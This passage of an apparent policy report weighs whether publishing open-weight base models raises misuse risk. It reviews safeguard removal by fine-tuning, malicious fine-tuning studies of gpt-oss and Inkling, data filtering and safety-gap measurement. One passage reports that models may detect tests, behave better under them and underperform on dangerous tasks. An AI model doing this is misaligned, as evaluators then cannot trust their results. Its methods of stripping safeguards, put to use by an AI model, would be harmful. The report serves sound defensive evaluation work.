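The base models scored higher on both measures in every pair. But the average is a poor guide to danger. With a different style of prompt, the 70-billion-weight base model got only 1.22 for obedience but still averaged 3.29, because the other marks are for clear and factual writing, whether or not it helps the person asking. The obedience marks are more informative, but the comparison may be unfair to the chat models. The altered 70-billion-weight chat model got only 3.14 for obedience, although Lermen and colleagues had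 altered the same model so that it hardly ever refused. A better-altered chat model might have matched the base model.

The study still shows that the base route can cost very little. If that route cost $20 instead of $500 in the invented example, publishing the base model would lower C from $200 to $20, even with ordinary safety tuning. The drop might matter to someone acting on impulse, though it would hardly matter to a determined person.

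For more demanding tasks, the altered chat model is probably more useful than the base model. Developers now use post-training, which a base model hasn't had, to teach models to reason at length, use tools and work through long jobs. A misuser who wanted help with a cyberattack would want those skills. The 2024 study measured single written answers from models that are now weak, so it can't settle how today's base and altered chat models compare.

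Whether the base or chat model is more harmful after tampering varies between model families. In the Qwen3 family, Hossain and colleagues found that altered base models tended to give more harmful answers than altered post-trained ones, with average scores of 0.84 and 0.76 at the four-billion-parameter size. In the Llama 3 family, the altered post-trained models tended to give more harmful answers, although the difference was small except in the smallest model. A reviewer therefore can't leave out the base model on the assumption that the altered chat model is the worst case.

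### Base models that already refuse

Some base models refuse harmful requests without separate safety tuning, which seems to make the base route less attractive. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three small base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both kinds refused about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random.

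Readers of the post suggested that the refusals came from the training data. Two of the three models came out after ChatGPT, when chatbot refusals had begun to appear on web pages, and the developer of one had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data. But the third model, LLaMA 1, was trained on web pages collected before ChatGPT and still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike those of its chat version, and in some it wrote that it did not understand. Another reader pointed out that the prompts cast the model as an "assistant", and that a model predicting what an assistant would write might well predict a refusal.

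A base model's refusal rate depends partly on the prompt, and the effect can be large. In a follow-up test on Pythia, an older research model, the base model refused 13% of harmful requests with a minimal prompt and 100% when the prompt first described a polite and helpful assistant. The rate may be worth reporting for ordinary users, but the refusals give almost no protection against deliberate misuse, because the person misusing the model writes the prompt.

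### Skill, convenience and likely actors

Whether people would take the chat route instead of the base route depends on who they are. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing a possible misuser by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and time. All six affect cost(v). For example, a trained biologist with no computing skills and a programmer who knows no biology would find different steps hard.

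Developers often leave these details out. Zhang compared the published safety policies of twelve companies and found that some did not describe the people they were worried about, while others used labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them. Magic, a developer of coding models, was unusually precise. One of its cases is a malicious actor who has the talent of a computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Most of the policies came from companies whose leading models are closed. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had mostly published no such policy, even though they have the least control after release.

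A fall in C matters most when it brings the ability within the budget of people who could not afford it before. A useful reference point is the second of five levels of attacker that the research organisation RAND defined for the theft of model weights: one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks and up to $10,000. In the invented example, this person could afford to remove ordinary refusals for $200 or to adapt the base model for $500, so publishing the base changes little. But they could not afford to remove a safeguard if doing so cost $50,000, and publishing the base model would then put the ability back within their reach.

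The table applies the same costs to three kinds of actor.

| Actor | Effect of adding the base if refusals cost $200 to remove | Effect of adding the base if the safeguard costs $50,000 to remove |
|---|---|---|
| A person with no technical skill | Small once someone has posted an altered chat model | Large if someone adapts the base and posts the result |
| A skilled person with up to $10,000 | Small, since they can afford either route | Large, since they can afford only the base route |
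| A well-funded group with experts | Small | Moderate, since it saves money and time |

Convenience matters most for unskilled people, who depend on versions that someone else has altered and posted. The pilot in CTC Sentinel included two such versions, which outsiders had made from open models and posted on mainstream sites for anyone to download. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Hadley writes that altered versions circulate as freely as the originals, and that people have removed the safeguards from large open models within days of release.

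A ready-made altered chat model is easier to use than a raw base model, which supports the argument that the base model adds nothing. The argument applies best to popular models, which many people want to alter. Nobody may publish an altered version of an obscure model, and an unskilled person would then have only the official checkpoints. Some altered versions also work worse than the originals. A reviewer can get a fair idea of how soon altered versions of a new model will appear by searching the hosting sites for those of earlier models in the family.

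Hadley argues that terrorists prefer technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and that an altered open model fits this description because nobody can log its use or withdraw access. This is convincing for small models, but the largest ones need expensive hardware or a company willing to host them, so they are not yet simple to run in private. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI helped with a real plot or attack, linked to more than 70 deaths. That count covers AI tools in general, so it does not show that violent people have turned to base models or altered ones.

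### What is left of the argument

The weakest premise is that refusals will stay easy to remove. They are easy to remove from most open models today, but a developer may find a better safeguard. If the base model is already public by then, the better safeguard will protect only the new chat model, and people will still have easy access to whatever the old base model can do. A developer that publishes a base model because today's refusals are weak also limits what it can gain from stronger ones later.

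The argument is mostly right for a chat model that has ordinary safety tuning and comes from a popular family whose altered versions appear quickly. Publishing the base model too adds little to what someone could already do by misusing the chat model, though it may save some people a little effort. The argument fails for a chat model with a durable safeguard, and it is doubtful for obscure models and for tasks where the base model needs only a good prompt.

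Even where the argument works, it doesn't show that the release is safe. In the top row of the first table, C is $200 with or without the base model. A developer that defends releasing its base model by arguing that refusals are cheap to remove can't also present the chat model's refusal rate as protection against misuse. It has to show instead that the models lack the dangerous ability or that people can already get it elsewhere.

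### Why filtering pretraining data protects both checkpoints

What developers put into the base model or leave out of it carries over to the chat model, but a safeguard added later exists only in the chat model. In the formula, the later safeguard raises the cost of the chat route but not the base route, so C can't rise above the cost of using the base model.

With filtering, the developer removes text about a dangerous subject before pretraining, so the model never learns it. Removing refusals from such a model achieves much less, because a misuser also has to teach it the subject. Its safety gap, the difference in dangerous capability with and without its safeguards, should be small. If filtering raised the cost of both routes in the invented example to $50,000, C would be $50,000 whether or not the developer published the base model.

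The main experiment on this is in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the data. For the others, they removed documents that might teach knowledge related to biological weapons. A program first searched every document for a list of suspect terms, and in one version of the filter a small language model then checked some of the documents that contained them. The strictest filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of midtraining documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

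The team measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On a harder version of the test, in which the model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps (weight updates) of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, failed within several hundred steps at most. Training on harmless text didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly disabled the post-training safeguard the team used for comparison.

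The protection is harder to judge in money. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which is not a serious obstacle, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a very large amount of training. They think finding good training material would be harder. The research dataset they used and its test questions cost their makers over $200,000, and they suggest that a misuser might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. If they are right, most of cost(v) for a filtered model is the price of data and expertise, but nobody has measured how much data a misuser would need.

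The models in this experiment had no formal instruction tuning, so the result applies most directly to base models. A chat model made from a filtered base should keep the protection as long as its later training doesn't teach the filtered subject. Midtraining might teach it, because that stage often concentrates on science and reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the midtraining data too, but a developer that filtered only the first stage might lose the protection during midtraining.

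### How far the result extends

Reviews published in 2026 praise filtering. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences available, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that it made a model more than ten times as resistant as post-training methods did. That figure comes from a 2025 experiment with biological text, apparently O'Brien and colleagues' own, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation of their findings.

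*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) adds evidence from models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from their training data made them worse at modelling viral proteins without harming their performance on others. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because the largest models cause the most concern.

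In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to about one billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. With filtering alone, about 100,000 tokens of medical text were enough for their largest model to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. That is far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The figures are not directly comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues used larger models and tested them with exam questions. But the contrast shows that the protection from filtering varies, and that a figure from one model and one test is weak evidence about another.

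Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger method. They filtered the data and, at regular intervals during pretraining, trained the model to become worse at predicting medical text. Restoring their largest model's medical ability then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the model lost little general ability. The advantage over filtering grew with the size of the model. Because this suppression happens before the base model is finished, it protects both the base and chat models. However, two million tokens is still not much text, and the method has yet to be demonstrated in a large model or a truly dangerous field.

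### Where filtering falls short

A model that hasn't learned a subject can still answer questions about it when the prompt contains the relevant information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models each question with the summary that contained its answer. The filtered models did well. Someone who connects a filtered model to a search engine or a collection of papers could therefore get around part of the protection.

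How much this matters depends on the information. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search engine can find it, a person could use the search engine directly, so the model adds less. The model might still help by explaining a difficult paper or combining several. Filtering is likely to be most useful where the knowledge is scattered or hard to find, and least useful where someone misusing the model already has the right documents and only needs help understanding them.

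The team found that circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous material, was a partial remedy. Models with this safeguard did badly on the questions even when given the answer. But no model withstood further training combined with supplied documents. Because circuit breaking is applied after pretraining, it protects only the checkpoints that receive it. If a developer applied it to the chat model but released the filtered base model without it, someone could still easily bypass the filtering by supplying documents to the base model.

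Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour, as the *Safety Pretraining* experiments on models with 1.7 billion weights show. The researchers gave each model the usual instruction and safety tuning, trained it further on harmless mathematics problems, and then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The table shows the effect of each successive change to the pretraining data.

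| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus material on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model slightly worse. The researchers attribute this to the model never having seen harmful requests and so not having learned to handle them. When they also marked harmful passages in the training data with a special tag, the attack success rate fell to 8.4%. The base model improved too. Before any instruction tuning, attacks against it succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 44% for a base model with ordinary pretraining.

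O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the two projects reached such different results because precise scientific facts are easier to filter out than general tendencies. Those facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove. A willingness to be rude or to go along with a harmful request doesn't depend on particular facts, and a model can pick it up almost anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

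*Safety Pretraining* therefore does more for H than for C. It makes both checkpoints behave better for ordinary users, and the improvement survives the kind of harmless retraining a small firm might do. But O'Brien and colleagues tested some of the project's filtered models and found that these did not consistently resist malicious training better than unfiltered ones.

Both approaches require retraining the base model, which is expensive. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) explores a cheaper option, in which a standard model learns safe behaviour from a safety-pretrained one. After further training on mathematics, the resulting model retained more of its safety than a model with ordinary safety tuning. It was also considerably more useful than the safety-pretrained model. But this method again changes a finished model, so people can still download the original if it is already public.

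Some dangerous knowledge is also hard to separate from useful knowledge. A biology filter can remove papers on enhancing viruses and leave most of biology in place, but good programmers need much of the same software knowledge that attackers need. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filtering dual-use information is hard to get right, but still judges filtering safer than relying on current post-training safeguards. A developer might reasonably filter out data on biological weapons and use other protections against cyberattacks. C could then be high for one ability and low for the other in the same release.

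The claim "we filtered the training data" describes a process, and its value to a reviewer depends on details that developers seldom give. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering in public, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that it worked. The inventory entry should record which subjects the developer filtered, at which stages of training, and whether anyone then tried to teach those subjects back to the base model as well as the chat model.

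## Choose which variants to test and measure their full ability

Few developers can test every checkpoint for every danger, so they have to choose. The rule "test the weakest variant" is ambiguous because "weakest" could refer to restraint or skill. The base model is usually the least restrained variant, but it is often not the most skilled, because it hasn't had the chat model's later training.

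Someone who downloads the release can remove the refusals from the most highly trained checkpoint, which takes little effort if the model has only ordinary safety tuning. The worst case is therefore usually a model that is as capable as the most-trained checkpoint but refuses as little as the least-trained one. If the release doesn't include such a model, the testers have to make it.

A checkpoint's name is a poor guide to how often it will comply with harmful requests. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) compares 14 models on 20 harmful requests. Among the models labeled "instruction-tuned", compliance ranged from 5% for a Gemma 2 model to 95% for a Mistral model. Rates from so few requests are rough, but noise can't explain a difference that large.

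### How much skill later training can add

DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, and then an official version in August 2026. On CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce known security flaws in real software, the preview scored 52.7 and the official version 83.3. Both scores come from *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a copy of DeepSeek's model card posted by Unsloth, a company that repackages open models.

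| Test | Pro, preview | Pro, August | Flash, preview | Flash, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (hard academic questions) | 37.7 | 42.7 | 34.8 | 37.8 |
| CyberGym (security flaws) | 52.7 | 83.3 | 38.7 | 76.7 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 12.8 | 62.7 | 7.3 | 54.4 |

The academic scores rose by three to five points and the agent scores by 30 to 50. The updates probably added little knowledge, but they made the models far better at applying the knowledge they had. Model size didn't reliably predict capability, since the updated Flash beat the larger Pro preview by 24 points on CyberGym.

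Part of the rise may come from better software around the model. DeepSeek tested the August version with its own agent software and the highest reasoning setting, but the card doesn't specify whether the preview was tested the same way.

It is also hard to tell whether the two Pro versions share a base model. The card describes the official version as "built on the DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Preview) model structure", but two models can have the same structure and different weights. The page's "Base model" field only names the official release that Unsloth copied. DeepSeek's launch announcement (2026) mentions "Major Agent upgrades" but not pretraining.

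Reports on Flash are a little more informative. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4 Flash API into public beta* (2026) reports that DeepSeek kept the preview's structure and size but retrained the model. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the improvement to "a fresh round of fine-tuning". The gains in both models therefore likely came after pretraining, though this is unconfirmed.

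If they did, a team with DeepSeek's skills might have reached a similar score by training the weights that were already public. A cybersecurity test of the preview alone would have missed this. Even if DeepSeek did change the base model, the preview's result would not show how the official version performs. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the affected tests whenever post-training methods, tool use or agent abilities change materially, which clearly applies to V4-Pro.

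### Which variant answers which question

A test result is only useful if the variant suits the question. The table lists six variants that a developer or reviewer might test.

| Variant | Question it answers | Type of claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Base model as shipped | What do people get if they prompt the untuned model directly? | Behaviour |
| Base model with light instruction tuning | What can the base model do once it follows requests? | Capability |
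| Chat model as shipped, with the developer's filters and settings | How does the product treat ordinary users? | Behaviour |
| Chat model without service-level safeguards | How much of that restraint is in the weights? | Behaviour |
| Helpful-only model | What can the trained model do when it doesn't refuse? | Capability |
| Maliciously fine-tuned model | How far could a skilled team push it in a dangerous field? | Capability |

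Light instruction tuning is a short round of training on ordinary requests and answers. For a capability test, the training examples should contain no refusals. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) uses a similar step for a different purpose. The researchers tested their base models by giving them the openings of harmful texts to complete, then tested them again after standard instruction tuning, and a third time after further training on harmless mathematics. Because the instruction tuning included refusals, the second test measured how well the safety training had worked, not what the base models could do.

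A developer with a small budget could first test the chat model as shipped, which covers most ordinary users, and a helpful-only version of the most skilled checkpoint, which is usually the closest affordable approximation to the worst case. The lightly tuned base model comes next. Testing it is more urgent if the chat model has a durable safeguard, because the base model may then be the easiest route to a dangerous ability.

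Malicious fine-tuning is the most expensive test, and it can start from either the base model or the chat model. A short trial of both would be safer than guessing which would become more dangerous.

### Why tests of base models mislead

Testers usually ask a chat model questions, but this works badly on a base model. In their study of prompting base models, Wang and colleagues report that the model tends to repeat the question, invent more questions, add background or answer in an unhelpful form. Sometimes it just writes "I don't know". A tester could easily mistake these responses for ignorance. Wang and colleagues found that base models did much better when the prompt contained a few worked examples, because the most natural continuation was then another answer.

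Refusal tests can make an incoherent model look safe. Suppose a base model gets 100 harmful requests, helps with 30, refuses 10 and gives off-topic answers to the other 60. A test that counts everything except help as safe would report 70% safe answers, even though the model helped with 75% of the 40 requests it addressed. Light instruction tuning could turn many of the 60 off-topic answers into ones that help with the harmful requests.

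Automatic judges' verdicts on such text can also be unreliable, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives examples involving incoherent answers. The paper separates whether an answer contains harmful content from whether it fulfils the request, two questions that testers often merge. A rambling answer may do neither and still not be a refusal. Testers can therefore sort answers into three groups (refused, tried and failed, helped) and report all three.

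A tester can measure a model's knowledge without having it write an answer. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions and compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as its next token. The most probable letter counts as the answer, even if the model would have written a refusal. This suits base models well because they are trained to predict the next token. However, it tests only what a model can recognise, not whether it could carry out a task.

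### What fair elicitation requires

Elicitation is fair when a low score reflects a lack of ability and not a poor test. It requires at least the following:

- The prompts should have the form the model expects. A base model needs text to continue, and a chat model needs its developer's conversation format. DeepSeek published V4-Pro-0813 with its own formatting scripts in place of the usual template, so a tester who guessed at the format might get a low score for that reason alone.
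- Reasoning models need their highest setting and enough room to work. For V4-Pro-0813, DeepSeek recommends allowing up to 384,000 tokens of output at the higher settings.
- Tests of practical skill should include the tools a misuser would have, such as a web browser or a command line.
- The model should get several attempts at each task, because a misuser would.
- Testers should set harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the model fails those too, the fault may lie in the set-up.
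- The team should record how much money, time, data and expertise it spent.

Small details can greatly change a model's score. For example, Olmo 3's base model nearly doubled its mathematics score with a better opening to each answer.

Asking a base model and a chat model the same chat-style question doesn't give them an equal chance to show their full ability. It is fairer for testers to spend the same effort on each model and find the method that works best for it.

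### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The most detailed public example of malicious fine-tuning comes from OpenAI. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before the company released it. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, specialist data and millions of dollars of computing, who could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

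The team started from a nearly finished checkpoint and trained it further with the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. It first made a helpful-only version by rewarding compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. The team then trained the model to be more skilled in each field.

#### Biology

For biology, the model learned to search the web while it reasoned. The training data included public and internal biology questions, as well as laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find. Early tests had shown that gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding such mistakes.

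The team compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a helpful-only version of the closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological risk, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Test | What it covers | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
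|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a threat | Worse | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failures in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

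The released model scored zero on the Gryphon test because it refused to answer, but after malicious fine-tuning it beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released model would have missed this ability. On ProtocolQA, which tests finding mistakes in protocols, the fine-tuned model still scored below the expert baseline of 54%, even though the team had trained it for that task.

The team also ran four tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

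A side experiment tested the effect of data filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology datasets. It had not made the same reduction for o4-mini, another of its models, yet helpful-only versions of the two did about equally well in biology. Halving the data seems to have made little difference, unlike the more thorough removal in *Deep Ignorance*.

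#### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program or system to find hidden text. The model had a command line and a web browser. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five simulated computer networks in which the model had to chain several steps.

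Training barely helped. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level. No model completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

The original model had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing also helped little. The trained model didn't browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing produced something helpful in only 4%. Most failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early.

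The team tried other ways to raise the scores, including training on another model's successful solutions and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points. Repeating whole attempts was more promising, and the team estimated its effect with this formula:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges solved at least once in k attempts, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how similar the attempts are. If the attempts are independent, α is 1. If the model keeps making the same mistakes, α is lower and extra attempts help less. For example, with a 20% chance of success per attempt, pass@10 would be 89% if the attempts were independent, but only 51% if α were 0.5.

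The team estimated from its own data that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. Someone searching open-source code for flaws in private could make that many attempts, but an attack on a live system would probably attract attention long before then.

#### Conclusion and limits

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability of open models but did not substantially advance it, and that the model's cybersecurity capability was well below the "High" level. The study contributed to the decision to release the model.

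Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their study could have understated the worst case for several reasons. The training data was fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. The agent software was basic, and other researchers had achieved more with systems that split a job among several agents. The team didn't try adding back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining, although dangerous abilities may depend more on such knowledge than on reasoning. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

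The comparison with other open models has a different bias, because the team didn't maliciously fine-tune those models or give them the same tools. Their worst-case capabilities are probably higher than their scores, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them, which is the safer direction for the error.

The study is a good but incomplete template for a release that includes a base model. OpenAI had no base model to publish, so starting from the post-trained checkpoint was reasonable. A developer that also publishes its base model needs to check whether applying the same training to that model would produce a more dangerous result.

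### Helpful-only tests of Inkling

In 2026 the company Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how it assessed them. The company ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations and fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests. It then tested these helpful-only variants on tasks involving cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The variants gave no new help with these tasks and performed about as well as existing open models.

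Thinking Machines correctly assumed that refusals are not a durable safeguard in an open model. It also asked whether features such as image input and easy customisation might make a dangerous ability easier to use even if the ability is not new, a question the gpt-oss study largely left out.

The fine-tuning the company describes taught the models to comply, not to be more skilled in a dangerous field. That makes it a helpful-only test in the table of variants, although the company calls it a study of "worst-case capabilities". Malicious fine-tuning might have revealed more capability. The difference could be small, as it was for gpt-oss in cybersecurity, or larger, as it might be in biology, where web-search training helped. The company's account gives no scores and doesn't name the comparison models, so readers can't judge how close the results were.

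It also doesn't mention a base checkpoint. Before applying the conclusion to the whole release, a reviewer would have to find out whether the company had published one.

### How the safety gap grows with size

Dombrowski and colleagues work at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. Their Safety Gap Toolkit is software for measuring a model's safety gap. The direct way would be to give the model realistic dangerous tasks, with and without its safeguards, and have experts mark the answers. No public test of this kind existed, and publishing one would be risky, so the toolkit estimates the result from two simpler measurements:

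effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = capability without safeguards − capability with safeguards

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions the model answers correctly. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover a field related to weapons or cyberattacks. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests the model tries to fulfil. Existing sets of such requests mostly covered common crimes, so the team used a language model to help write about 1,100 new ones.

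The tests covered Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. In the Llama family, accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%.

If removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% at every model size, effective capability rises from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest model and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest. The gap therefore grows with model size, from about 0.50 to 0.77. With safeguards in place, the two models look almost equally safe, so testing only the released models would not show that the largest poses a greater risk.

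The formula probably understates the effect of size. A model that always complied and answered at random would score 0.25. Correcting for guessing lowers an accuracy of 55% to about 40%, and 85% to about 80%. The largest model's corrected accuracy is about twice the smallest's, although its raw score is only about 1.5 times as high.

In another respect, the formula may overstate the danger. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model that recognises the right answer to a harmless question may still fail to give accurate instructions for a dangerous one. The pattern also comes from only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist removal.

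The method used to remove safeguards also affects how much ability the model keeps. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. A method that needs no training left quality almost unchanged. This difference didn't show up in the multiple-choice scores. A developer who tests a model damaged by a crude method could therefore underestimate what a more careful person would get. Comparing quality on harmless tasks before and after removal is an easy way to catch the problem.

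FAR.AI built the toolkit for chat models, and its paper *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* warns that using the toolkit on base models may require changes. For a mixed release, the toolkit gives a quick estimate for the chat model, but the base model needs its own prompts or light tuning.

### Is a developer's worst-case test an upper bound?

Strictly speaking, no test of this kind can give an upper bound on what a model can do, because a failed attempt proves only that one team, with certain methods and a certain budget, didn't bring the ability out. A failure therefore doesn't give a lower bound on C, the cost of the cheapest route to a dangerous ability. A success proves that the model has the ability and, if we know how much the attempt cost, gives an upper bound on C.

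Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour than ordinary tests do. The phrase is fair if it means the estimate is closer to the truth, but it would mislead a developer who took it as a guarantee.

A strong test can still give a practical upper bound on what some people could get a model to do. OpenAI used its best training methods, expert data and a large computing budget, and it notes that a novice probably couldn't have assembled some of the data. Someone with $10,000 and a few weeks was unlikely to do better at the time. This argument doesn't apply to a government or a large criminal group, which might spend more than the developer did.

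The evidence from these tests also gets weaker with age. Published weights stay the same, but training methods, agent software and data improve, and anyone can apply them to an old model. When Wallace and colleagues made their biology data, the best model they used to insert errors was o3. In their cybersecurity tests, the model used tools poorly and tended to give up, which hurt its results. DeepSeek's later models show how much agent performance can improve without a change in architecture. Someone applying 2026 methods to gpt-oss might well get better performance from it than OpenAI did in 2025.

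According to Tse and colleagues, frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves better when it detects a test will have a misleadingly high refusal rate. It could also perform below its ability on a dangerous task. One advantage of malicious fine-tuning over prompting is that rewarding success on similar tasks should make this underperformance less likely, though still possible. Thinking Machines had an outside group, Apollo Research, check Inkling for evaluation awareness.

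A model with web access might also inflate its score by looking up the solution to a challenge instead of solving it. Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that contained solutions and found no cases of the model cheating through its browser.

A developer should therefore report a worst-case result with its date, budget and methods, and leave a margin between the score and any danger threshold. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement, but it should be wider for a base model that has had only a quick test, and for a field such as cybersecurity, where later training has recently produced large gains.

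### Open problems in testing altered models

Few developers have published such tests. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025, and only the documentation for gpt-oss included test results for deliberately altered models. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. Thinking Machines has since published such results for Inkling.

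Researchers have not agreed on how to run these tests. Casper and colleagues describe the two available toolkits, from FAR.AI and from Hossain and colleagues, as useful but incomplete. Results depend heavily on prompts and training settings, so a small change to either can make the same safeguard look strong or weak. Researchers also measure an attack's difficulty in different units, such as training steps, amount of text, computing power or human effort. Thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a safeguard that resists that many may still be weak.

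Most studies alter models by fine-tuning them. Merging two models, compressing a model or training a new one on another model's answers can also weaken safety, but researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant safeguards against deliberate use of these methods. This gap matters more when a release includes several related checkpoints, because people have more models to combine. Testing each model separately would miss a danger that appears only when someone merges the base and chat models.

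Testing every alteration would take too much work, and nobody yet knows which few would find most of the problems. The work also grows with the number of models, and hosting sites carry thousands of modified versions. If researchers could identify a small set of alterations whose results reliably predict the rest, developers could test far more of their checkpoints. Until then, a developer that tests only one kind of alteration should name it, because Casper and colleagues warn that superficial safeguards can do well on a narrow test.

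### Which outside evaluators get unrestrained models

Outside evaluators can check a developer's results only if they have the right variant, and before an open release they depend on the developer to provide it. After release they can download the weights and alter them, but by then the release can't be undone.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected information on the access eight developers gave to models such as GPT-5. Much of it came from the companies' own survey answers.

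| Developer | Most open access reported for outside evaluators |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helpful-only or base model |
| xAI | Helpful-only or base model |
| Z.ai | Helpful-only or base model |
| Google DeepMind | Ordinary model with safety filters off |
| Anthropic | Pre-release versions; no mention of helpful-only or base access |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No outside testing mentioned |

OpenAI named its evaluators, who included SecureBio, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, but didn't say which received the most open access. Z.ai named a Chinese government-affiliated academy as its partner for general safety tests and set no limit on queries. xAI didn't name its evaluators. Google DeepMind's arrangement tests the restraint in the model's weights but not what the model could do without it.

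The survey treats "helpful-only or base model" as one level of access, so the answers don't show which of the two an evaluator received. An evaluator with only a base model might find much less agentic skill in the model than one with a helpful-only version.

The EU's code of practice for AI developers is similarly ambiguous. It mentions giving evaluators the versions "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented", which could mean the base model or a helpful-only version of the finished model. FAR.AI tested Inkling for dangerous capabilities before release, but Thinking Machines doesn't say whether FAR.AI received the helpful-only variants or only the ordinary model. An evaluator negotiating access to a mixed release should ask for both the base model and a helpful-only version of the most capable checkpoint, with permission to fine-tune them.

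## Compare the results with models already available

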